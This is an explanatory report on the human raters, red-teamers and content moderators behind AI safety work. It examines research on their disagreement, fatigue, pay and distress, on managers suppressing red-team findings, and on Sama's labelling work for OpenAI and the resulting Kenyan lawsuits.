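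The word "expert" covers a wide range of people. In *MetaHarm* (2025), domain experts, crowdworkers and the model GPT-4-Turbo labelled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The experts were ten students of communication and digital media with extensive training in the categories of harm. Over four months they labelled an average of at least 1,900 videos each, and they were told to skim any video longer than five minutes. They may have done this well, but a reader who saw only "labelled by domain experts" would probably not picture students.

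Neither study tests whether experts find more faults than crowdworkers when attacking a model. Anthropic's tabletop exercise, in which a team of generalists beat a team of specialists, comes closer to testing this, but the teams were planning a defence against a crop disease rather than attacking a model.

People's backgrounds also affect what they consider harmful. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images on a five-point scale. Ratings differed between ethnic groups by more than chance would explain, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and the topic of the image. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses an earlier collection of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, in which the raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects.

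A statistically significant difference probably exists, but it isn't necessarily large. With that many comments, even a gap of a few hundredths of a point could be significant. Companies also have good reason not to ask workers about their religion or sexuality, let alone publish the answers. They could instead report how much the ratings changed when a different group judged the same items, which might be more useful and less intrusive.

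A red-teamer's background can be a kind of expertise. The KAIST exercise that Feffer and colleagues used as a template required red-teamers with experience of stereotypes in Korea, which a doctorate in computer science would not have provided.

### How far experts agree

Even highly qualified people can disagree about whether an answer is safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. They had a detailed scoring guide and a 90-minute session beforehand to practise and discuss it.

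The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers usually consider an ICC below 0.4 poor, and the eight factors scored between 0.09 and 0.30. Answers that might encourage suicide, self-harm or hallucinations were among the most disputed, and those about attention deficit disorder were the least disputed.

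These figures overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The ICC is low when raters disagree, but also when the answers they rate are very similar. On average, a score was only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores.

But a small difference in scores can change a decision. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clear the chatbot was about its limits, while another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, a company would have failed at least 92% of the answers using the first psychiatrist's scores and passed essentially all of them using the second's.

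In interviews, both psychiatrists gave sensible reasons for their scores. The stricter one gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot couldn't know how isolated a user was or whom they could turn to. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. A third psychiatrist cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might drive them away. The three disagreed about what a chatbot should do, so reading the replies more carefully wouldn't settle their differences. An average of their scores might not match what any of them believed.

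Jafari and colleagues had only three psychiatrists, so they can't show how common each view is. Agreement was also poor in a larger group, the 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). Their 488 ratings of worrying chatbot behaviour had an intraclass correlation of 0.31. A model's ratings correlated better with an individual clinician's (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). The model may simply be more consistent, so this doesn't show that it is more accurate.

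Safety researchers have similar trouble judging each other's field. *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. To find out which proposals were good, they asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 model-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

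In the first round, researchers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the final test of 92 pairs, the chosen labels matched other researchers' scores an estimated 77% of the time. But Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs on which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart, so the 77% describes agreement on relatively clear cases. Corrected for chance, it is a kappa of about 0.54, compared with 0.06 for the first round.

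The researchers were also in a hurry. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough for a considered opinion. More time might have raised agreement, but the transcripts suggest that it wouldn't have removed all the disagreement. Baig and colleagues had a model sort the causes:

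| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

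Misreading and ignorance of earlier work, the causes that most resemble poor work, account for 26%. Differences in expectations and values account for 44%. Experience could eventually show whose expectations were right, but it couldn't settle how to weigh a proposal's importance against its novelty.

The cause of disagreement matters because it determines whether more raters would help. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of five would be right about 72% of the time. But if they disagree about values, the majority verdict mainly reflects which values are more common on the panel. Readers can't tell which is the case when a company reports only an average score or the majority's choice.

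### Training and discussion

The evidence that training reduces such disagreements is mixed. The psychiatrists still disagreed after their 90 minutes of practice, although there was no untrained group to compare them with. In *TASTE*, discussion helped less than the headline figures suggest. Among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% afterwards, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, this rise could easily be chance. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly, from 53% to 49%.

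Longer contact may work better. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters met regularly to talk through difficult comments, and the researchers measured their agreement every week. The raters found the meetings useful, and one said they helped with comments that were hard to label. The researchers compared the results with labels from crowdworkers who received no feedback, but the crowdworkers were different people working in a different way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the meetings.

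A narrower question may also help, because deciding whether a reply is safe may be easier than giving it eight separate scores. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians used a shared guide to rate how safely chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. A model using the same guide matched the clinicians' consensus in the vast majority of cases. That consensus could still leave out some concerns that divided the psychiatrists.

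### Rare problems, fatigue and pay

Almost everything reviewers read is harmless, a difficulty many raters don't face. Psychologists have found that people looking for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

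Professional training doesn't eliminate the effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous conversations in a training exercise where half the conversations are dangerous. If the fourfold increase in misses also applied to reading, the reviewer could miss 40% on the job. Reading a conversation is slower and less visual than scanning an X-ray, so the real increase might be smaller. But the lack of caution that Anthropic reported among employees approving its coding agent's commands fits the same pattern.

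Simple remedies have mostly failed. In one set of experiments, researchers tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also led to more false alarms. Since slowing people down did not help, giving reviewers more time per item may not be enough.

Fatigue is harder to assess from the available evidence. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three raters who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. As the work went on, they more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, so the chance of a label repeating the previous one rose from roughly 31% to 44%. For two of the three raters, long runs became more common from the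 fifth batch onwards, at about the same time as kappa fell most steeply. This suggests that the raters were paying less attention, but later batches may also have contained more texts of the same kind. A study of three people labelling sentiment also can't show how quickly safety workers tire.

Time pressure is likely to affect people differently because they work at different speeds. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), the fastest social media moderator took an average of 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest took 45. A quota that suited the fastest would be impossible for the slowest. These averages don't show who was more accurate, and the researchers didn't test how deadlines affected accuracy.

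Zhang and colleagues argue that social media companies damaged their own moderation by demanding speed without giving moderators enough support. Many moderators left, even though people in the job build up specialist knowledge over time, for example in recognising terrorist material. Zhang and colleagues fear the same for red-teaming and want software that trains people to do the work well. Their essay contains no experiment, but it gives a reason to ask about staff turnover as well as workload.

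The review in *Counting on Consensus* (2026) finds that bonuses for good performance can improve the work, depending on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. Flat payments per item can leave careful workers with very low hourly pay, so the review recommends fair hourly rates and no excessive time limits. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) warns that large bonuses alone may not produce better work.

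*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested a task closer to the work of AI raters. Workers on the recruitment platform Prolific chose the better of two answers in pairs from a safety dataset. They could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by correctly answering a test item that looked like the others. But the researchers had selected the other items from those where an existing model predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence. A bonus that encourages attention on clear cases might do little for difficult ones, where a careful worker can still reach an answer that the company considers wrong.

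Rewards may help people find rare problems too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But how often a target appeared affected performance more than how much it was worth.

### Workers who submit AI answers

All of this assumes that people do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested that assumption in July and August 2025 by surveying 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy. The researchers recorded copying, pasting and typing. They suspected AI use if people copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI.

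They flagged 8% of the 50 people who took the basic version on Prolific, compared with 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform for small paid tasks. Both groups took the same survey for $15 an hour, and everyone had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so neither pay nor approval ratings can explain the difference. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

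Only 67% of the flagged people answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The flagged people's written answers were also more alike, and the same effect among raters could inflate agreement. They were less likely to support strict rules on data from drones, but Xu and Malkin can't tell whether the AI or careless clicking caused this.

It is difficult to stop workers from using AI, or even to find out by asking them. Nobody on Prolific admitted using it, including those whose behaviour suggested they had. When the researchers asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they flagged nobody in it, but they had suspected only four people in the original group, so this could have been chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried blocking copy and paste, but some people seem to have disabled the block, and 29% of the group gave irrelevant answers or answered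 open questions with little more than "yes" or "no".

Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and a short survey differs from a safety-rating job. AI companies' vendors may screen workers more carefully or watch them more closely. The figures may also be out of date, because they predate the wide availability of agents that can fill in a web form without copying and pasting. Even so, a tenfold difference between two platforms is a good reason to want to know which vendor supplied a company's raters.

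### Which facts matter most

The ranking below goes by how strong the evidence is that each fact affects the work. It favours large effects that researchers have seen in people, especially more than once:

| Rank | Fact about the workers or their task | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How rarely real problems appear | Four times as many misses; professionals affected too | Images, not conversations |
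| 2 | Where workers come from and whether they use AI | Suspected AI use of 8% on one platform and 84% on another | A survey, with about 50 people in each group |
| 3 | Personal background | Differences in judgements of harm in two collections of ratings | Significant differences may still be small |
| 4 | Professional outlook | Two psychiatrists with opposite verdicts on the same answers | Only three psychiatrists |
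| 5 | Expertise | Crowdworkers more generous on 18 of 21 measures | Empathy, not danger |
| 6 | Instructions | More than 20,000 attacks | The attackers were models |
| 7 | Pay and bonuses | Bonuses help on some tasks | Depends on the task and criteria |
| 8 | Training and discussion | Agreement up from 59% to 68% on confident judgements | Could be chance |
| 9 | Fatigue and time pressure | More repeated labels in later batches | Three raters, with no test of deadlines |

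Instructions would rank higher if a similar experiment with human red-teamers gave the same results. Fatigue ranks last because the evidence comes from so few people, but it could easily matter more than several of the facts above it. A vendor that records when each rater submits each label could repeat the fatigue analysis with thousands of people.

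## What workers and their managers report

Many of the experiments on quality used students, survey-takers or AI models as stand-ins for safety workers, whereas surveys and interviews reach people who do the job. Their accounts often conflate the claim that poor conditions harm workers with the claim that poor conditions make the safety work worse. The first can be true without the second, because an exhausted rater on $15 an hour may still be accurate. Safety work can also suffer when pay is good, for example if a red-teamer reports nothing because a manager wants a clean result.

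### Raters in the United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the fullest account of American raters. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated search results or chatbot answers, and some had done red-teaming.

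The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. About a quarter of all the workers, and 56% of the independent contractors, got no pay for training.

Unpaid time makes an hourly rate hard to interpret. Someone who worked 29 hours at Anthropic's stated minimum of $16 an hour and waited another eight hours without pay would average about $12.50 an hour.

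The answers about the work itself are more relevant to safety claims. Only 14% of respondents said the standards they had to meet were completely clear. Most had a target time for each task, and more than half of those who did said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Every week, a third escalated or skipped tasks for this reason. Skipping is better than guessing, but if raters skip the longest and most complicated items, the finished ratings will cover too many easy ones.

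One Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Workers who took ten minutes were still paid for only five.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% of respondents regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, but that figure includes everyone who did not answer "never". A fairer figure, though still a high one, is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more.

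Some of the interviews point to problems that readers of a system card could easily miss. A former worker on the platform Outlier had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. That rule gives red-teamers a reason to repeat tricks that work rather than try new ones. If the platform also discards expired tasks, the AI company won't learn how often attempts fail.

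Another worker, who has a PhD, said a company recruited experts in areas of biology and then gave them almost the same work as everyone else. A vendor that did this could truthfully say that many of its raters have doctorates, even if few of them rate anything in their own field.

Pressure on vendors may explain some of this. One worker recalled that the man in charge of Google rating projects told raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet won the project. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva found that a single client can provide 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor that depends this much on one client has good reason to promise fast work.

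The survey also covers support for people who see disturbing material. Of the respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental-health services, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on such content. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for this work, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused. In those cases, a signed form is poor evidence that the worker agreed freely.

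### Playing a harmful role

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming causes a strain that content moderation doesn't, because red-teamers have to help create disturbing material as well as look at it. A red-teamer may spend hours thinking and writing like a white supremacist, and may come to wonder what kind of person they are if they do it well.

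The evidence is mostly indirect. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when they communicated with her only by text, which is closer to red-teaming a chatbot.

Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for remedies. Actors use exercises to leave a disturbing character behind, and some therapists' employers vary their caseloads. Conflict photographers learn to treat exposure like a dose of radiation and watch for signs that they have had too much. Content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental-health services were no less distressed than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the services fail, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek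 help, but it is a reason to ask whether red-teamers can talk to each other, as well as whether the company offers counselling.

Pendse and colleagues also argue that less stressed red-teamers would be more inventive and find more flaws. They present this as a question for future research, and their paper includes no new data.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the strain of red-teaming in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

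Participants' distress rose sharply. The average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, so if those changes followed a normal curve, about six in seven participants ended the task more distressed. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One said her heart was pounding and she found herself accepting the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them.

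Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how much of the participants' distress came from playing a role and how much from reading insults about themselves. Most red-teamers work on less personal subjects. But the researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they provided a meditation break and a debriefing. The effects could be worse on a platform without such screening and support.

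The participants also valued their role in protecting others and felt more capable, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They based attacks on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. The participants judged that 52 of their 82 attacks succeeded. No outsiders tried the same task, so the study doesn't show that people who have experienced a prejudice are better at finding it.

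Participants who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58). The study had 20 participants and tested several correlations, so this may be chance. If it holds up, the most conscientious red-teamers would suffer most and might be the first to leave, which could make the red-teaming worse.

### When managers want the defenders to win

The best evidence that an employer can spoil safety work concerns the timing of testing more than pay or distress. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including a product manager and five university researchers. Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. Fixing a serious problem that late is expensive and causes delays.

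Some managers discouraged such findings. One red-teamer said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another tested a weather-forecasting system that used AI. His team found that it could get into the system and pause its sensors, a flaw in the basic design that the defenders couldn't fix. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

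Interference of this kind can cancel out the testers' skill, and a list of their qualifications would not reveal it. The better team of ten in the earlier example had only an 11% chance of missing a serious flaw. If managers suppress half of such findings, the chance that the company fails to report the flaw rises to 55%. A reader who initially thought a flaw was 50% likely should then still think it 36% likely after a clean report, about the same as after a clean report from the much weaker team.

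Other managers narrowed the work in advance. At a social media company, four people monitored a chatbot's comments for a fixed list of keywords, each covering part of the list. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand banned terms. Such tests can show that a model avoids certain words, but they would miss dangerous advice phrased in ordinary language. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on safety, because regulators would probably go after only the worst.

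Red-teamers often lacked the standing to object. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained of its effects on their lives.

Ren and colleagues show that these things happen, but not how often. More than half of their participants had less than a year's experience, and some Chinese companies test mainly for content the government bans. Companies outside China also have an incentive to avoid late, expensive findings, so it would be worth asking red-teamers at American companies whether a manager has ever told them to stop.

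### Warning workers about harmful content

Task designers write many of the tasks that workers do and post them on platforms such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, about tasks such as labelling hate speech or prompting a model to produce violent content. All but one of the designers were in the United States.

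They had different ideas of what counts as a warning. One thought an honest description of the task was enough, while another warned that the task might cause "fear and depression". A third told workers they could leave at any time, but anyone who left early lost their pay.

Designers who held back on warnings and filters feared that these would shrink the pool of workers and slow the project. Some also worried that a warning would bias the answers, since people who expect hate speech may see more of it. One turned off Prolific's filter for sensitive tasks because he wanted the reactions of people the content would upset. An industry designer said that nobody at his company would face consequences for failing to inform workers.

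The worry about bias makes sense in a study of spontaneous reactions, but less sense when workers apply a detailed guide to decide whether an answer breaks a rule. Other designers thought warnings improved the data by building trust and preparing people for the task. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. That is only an impression, but a company could test it by warning a random half of its workers and comparing the two groups' accuracy.

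In a second study, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform staff to help design better warnings. The researchers met each person separately so that workers could speak freely, and showed them mock-ups to criticise. The groups wanted different things:

| Issue | Workers | Task designers | Platform staff |
|---|---|---|---|
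| Warnings | Enough detail to decide | Control over the wording; enough people still taking part | Standard categories that fit regulations |
| Filters | Protection, though some feared losing work | A large and varied pool of workers | Filters by topic, if software can sort tasks reliably |
| Stopping partway | No penalty, and part of the pay | Completed tasks, though some would accept part payment | Few abandoned tasks |
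| Pay | Some suggested $30 to $50 an hour | A small premium, or more only for severe content | Pay that reflects the strain, within limits on cost |
| After a bad experience | A reply, and perhaps compensation | A chance to correct mistakes | Continued trust in the platform |

Pay was the hardest issue to settle. One worker earned $12.50 an hour for this kind of task and wanted more, but a designer feared that extra money would tempt people to take on material that could hurt them. A platform representative suggested letting workers choose between answering one harmful question and answering five harmless ones for the same pay. This works only if the platform has enough harmless tasks. He also wanted to tell workers the odds of seeing something harmful, such as 1 in 100.

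A well-meant warning can fail because people disagree about what "sensitive" means. One designer took it to mean private information, and another thought of the nudity and drug warnings on Netflix. Workers also do not always know their own limits. One realised only after seeing a violent fight in a task that she never wanted to see people getting injured.

### Evidence for the two claims

Set side by side, the studies support the claim about harm to workers more strongly than the claim about harm to the work:

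| Study | How researchers found people | Harm to workers | Worse safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Social media and worker networks | Low pay, unpaid time, little support | Workers' reports of rushed and untrained ratings, with no measure of accuracy |
| Pendse and colleagues | No new participants | Comparison with other professions | Untested suggestion about creativity |
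| Kim and colleagues | Korean online forums | Distress measured before and after | Not tested |
| Ren and colleagues | Social networks and referrals | Reports of strain without support | First-hand accounts of managers limiting or stopping tests |
| Qian and colleagues, *Locating Risk* | Social media, publications and referrals | Designers' accounts of workers' complaints | One designer's impression of vaguer answers |
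| Qian and colleagues, *Worker Discretion Advised* | LinkedIn, Reddit and referrals | Workers' accounts of upsetting tasks | Not tested |

The causes also differ. Higher pay and counselling might help raters a great deal, but they wouldn't stop a manager from ending a test that was going badly. A red team could be fully independent of the product's developers and still have nobody to talk to after a day of writing abusive text.

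### Who answers, and who can speak

Workers with complaints have more reason than contented ones to answer a survey about their conditions. When TechEquity and AWU-CWA invited people to take their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they said that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power", which may have put off people who dislike unions. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. For *Every Google Worker*, Alphabet Workers Union emailed nearly 26,000 people who worked for Google's vendors in 2022, and 1,853 replied. Readers can use that 7% response rate to judge the room for bias, which is large.

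The 160 respondents in 2025 were also a small part of the workforce. The Nation reports that GlobalLogic alone employed about 1,400 raters for Google. The union had an interest in the findings too, since it was campaigning for better pay and conditions for GlobalLogic's raters when it published them. The survey therefore doesn't reliably show that 46% of American raters often work without adequate training. Comparisons within the survey are somewhat safer. If angry contractors and angry full-time employees were equally likely to respond, the gap in unpaid training between contractors (56%) and full-time employees (10%) would still be informative. A few credible accounts are also enough to show that a practice such as withholding pay for a failed attack exists.

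Feedback forms can also hide harm, because the workers a task hurts most are the least likely to complete them. One crowdworker told Qian and colleagues that she had skipped a feedback form because the task had left her too stressed to fill it in. A designer in *Locating Risk* pointed out that workers who quit early never saw the form.

Confidentiality agreements further limit what workers can report. AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their sources anonymous to protect them from retaliation, and one worker said her agreement barred her from describing the job even on her CV. Some participants in *Worker Discretion Advised* couldn't share their tasks because of company policy, so the researchers discussed example tasks with them. According to Silva, Amazon checks whether the staff of labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace sign non-disclosure agreements, but its promotional material gives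 no sign that it checks their working conditions. Amazon replied that its supply chain standards require all suppliers to keep conditions safe and treat workers with respect.

Companies have good reason for some of this secrecy, because a published jailbreak can help attackers. Pendse and colleagues note that the agreements typically cover such discoveries but may not cover how the work made people feel. A red-teamer may therefore be free to say that she has nightmares, but not that her team had two days to test a model or that a manager dropped the team's worst finding. The agreements restrict evidence about the quality of the work more than evidence about harm to workers, which may partly explain why the evidence on quality is so thin.

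## Lawsuits, leaks and investigations

Despite confidentiality agreements, outsiders have learned a good deal about a few vendors from leaked documents, court cases and complaints to regulators. They know most about Sama, a San Francisco firm that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. Sama, which was going into liquidation by November 2026, had marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

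### Sama's work for OpenAI

Before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI wanted a filter that could detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in text, and it needed examples labelled by people to train it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, reported that starting in November 2021, OpenAI had sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled them. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's Kenyan employees had contributed to the filter and that it had become part of ChatGPT.

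Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. The companies gave different accounts of several points:

| Point | Workers and internal documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no targets |
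| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; managers refused one worker's requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time | Understood that Sama offered individual counselling |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed a TIME article about Facebook moderators | OpenAI had asked for illegal images | There had been a miscommunication about the images |

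The lowest-paid workers took home close to $1.52 an hour by Sama's figures, and less by the workers' figures. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. If OpenAI had truthfully disclosed that it paid $12.50 an hour for labelling, but nothing else, readers would have overestimated the workers' pay at least threefold.

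The dispute over workload matters more for the filter's quality. A worker who labels 250 passages in nine hours has just over two minutes for each, while one who labels 70 has nearly eight. Some passages had well over 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If the workers' figure is right, they must have skimmed the longest passages or made up the time on shorter ones. They could earn commission for both speed and accuracy. Nobody has published figures on how accurate their labels were.

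In one internal document, a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence. The story began with a rape but later left the victim's consent unclear. The document contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. Without one, workers could have labelled such passages differently from one another, and the filter would have been trained on the inconsistent labels.

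OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without penalty, Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content, and specially trained people would handle sensitive material. The phrase suggests that OpenAI relied on assurances without checking them.

The work ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. That February, Sama had begun a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. According to a billing document, some of the 1,400 images it delivered fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the pilot began, and that Sama had since dismissed the employees who failed to vet the request properly. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

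But TIME had also published an article that month about the poor pay and conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Both reasons may have contributed to the decision. Most of the workers moved to other projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs.

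OpenAI could have disclosed much of this by stating the workers' location, take-home pay and daily quota in a few lines of documentation about the filter. The Foundation Model Transparency Index might still have missed the project, because it covers only a company's largest data sources and OpenAI valued its work with Sama at about $150,000.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

The lawsuits that followed concern Sama's Facebook moderators, so they will not settle the dispute over OpenAI's labelling. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* traces three cases against Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, brought the first in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental-health support and union busting. Lawsuits can reduce the flow of information as well as increase it. A month after Motaung sued, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court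 to stop him speaking to the press, arguing that he could prejudice the case.

The second case began after Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi closed in early 2023. Nothias writes that Meta decided to close it, whereas Sama described leaving content moderation as its own choice. More than 180 moderators sued. *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023) reports the moderators' claims that they had lost their jobs for organising a union and could not then get the same work at Majorel, Facebook's new contractor, because of a blacklist.

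Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it and that it did not employ the moderators. The judges rejected the jurisdiction argument, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. At an earlier stage of the second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. If courts elsewhere took the same view, an AI company whose contractors work in its own tools would find it harder to treat their conditions as the vendor's responsibility.

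In 2023, the court also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care for moderators while the case continued, but later refused to hold the company in contempt. Meta entered confidential mediation that August, and the talks collapsed in October. A settlement might have brought the moderators money sooner, but the public would probably have learned less. The court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nothias described the cases as still in progress that spring. The judges had mainly decided that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, and had yet to decide whether their allegations were true.

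The third case deals most directly with the quality of the moderators' work. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group allege that Facebook amplified hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and removed them too slowly or not at all. Among other things, they want Facebook to employ enough competent moderators who know the necessary languages and cultures. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case.

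Meta's moderation reports could have shown any shortage of staff years earlier if they had covered the relevant languages. EU rules require Meta to report how many moderators it has for Estonian, but not for Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. No similar rule required Meta to tell Ethiopians how many moderators could read their posts.

### How Sama ended

In April 2026, Meta ended another contract with Sama, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. Sama said it had tried and failed to get an extension. A spokeswoman quoted in TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026) said affected staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

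*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports a later suit against Meta and Sama for an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings per person. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that creditors had learned by letter that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits, but losing Meta's contract seven months earlier must have hurt too.

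*IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) faults the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, for checking Sama's working conditions but not its dependence on a few clients. Workers could have learned of that danger from Sama's accounts or a breakdown of its revenue by client. After TIME's 2022 article on the Facebook moderators, Sama removed evidence of its work for a Lufthansa subsidiary from its website at the subsidiary's request.

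The liquidation could also make the older disputes harder to resolve. Sama's records should show whether its workers labelled 70 or 250 passages a shift for OpenAI, but outsiders may never see them if the company's remaining managers or liquidators discard them. Pressure on Meta is likely to grow, since it will still have money to pay any compensation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, is calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

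### Scale AI and proof of who did the work

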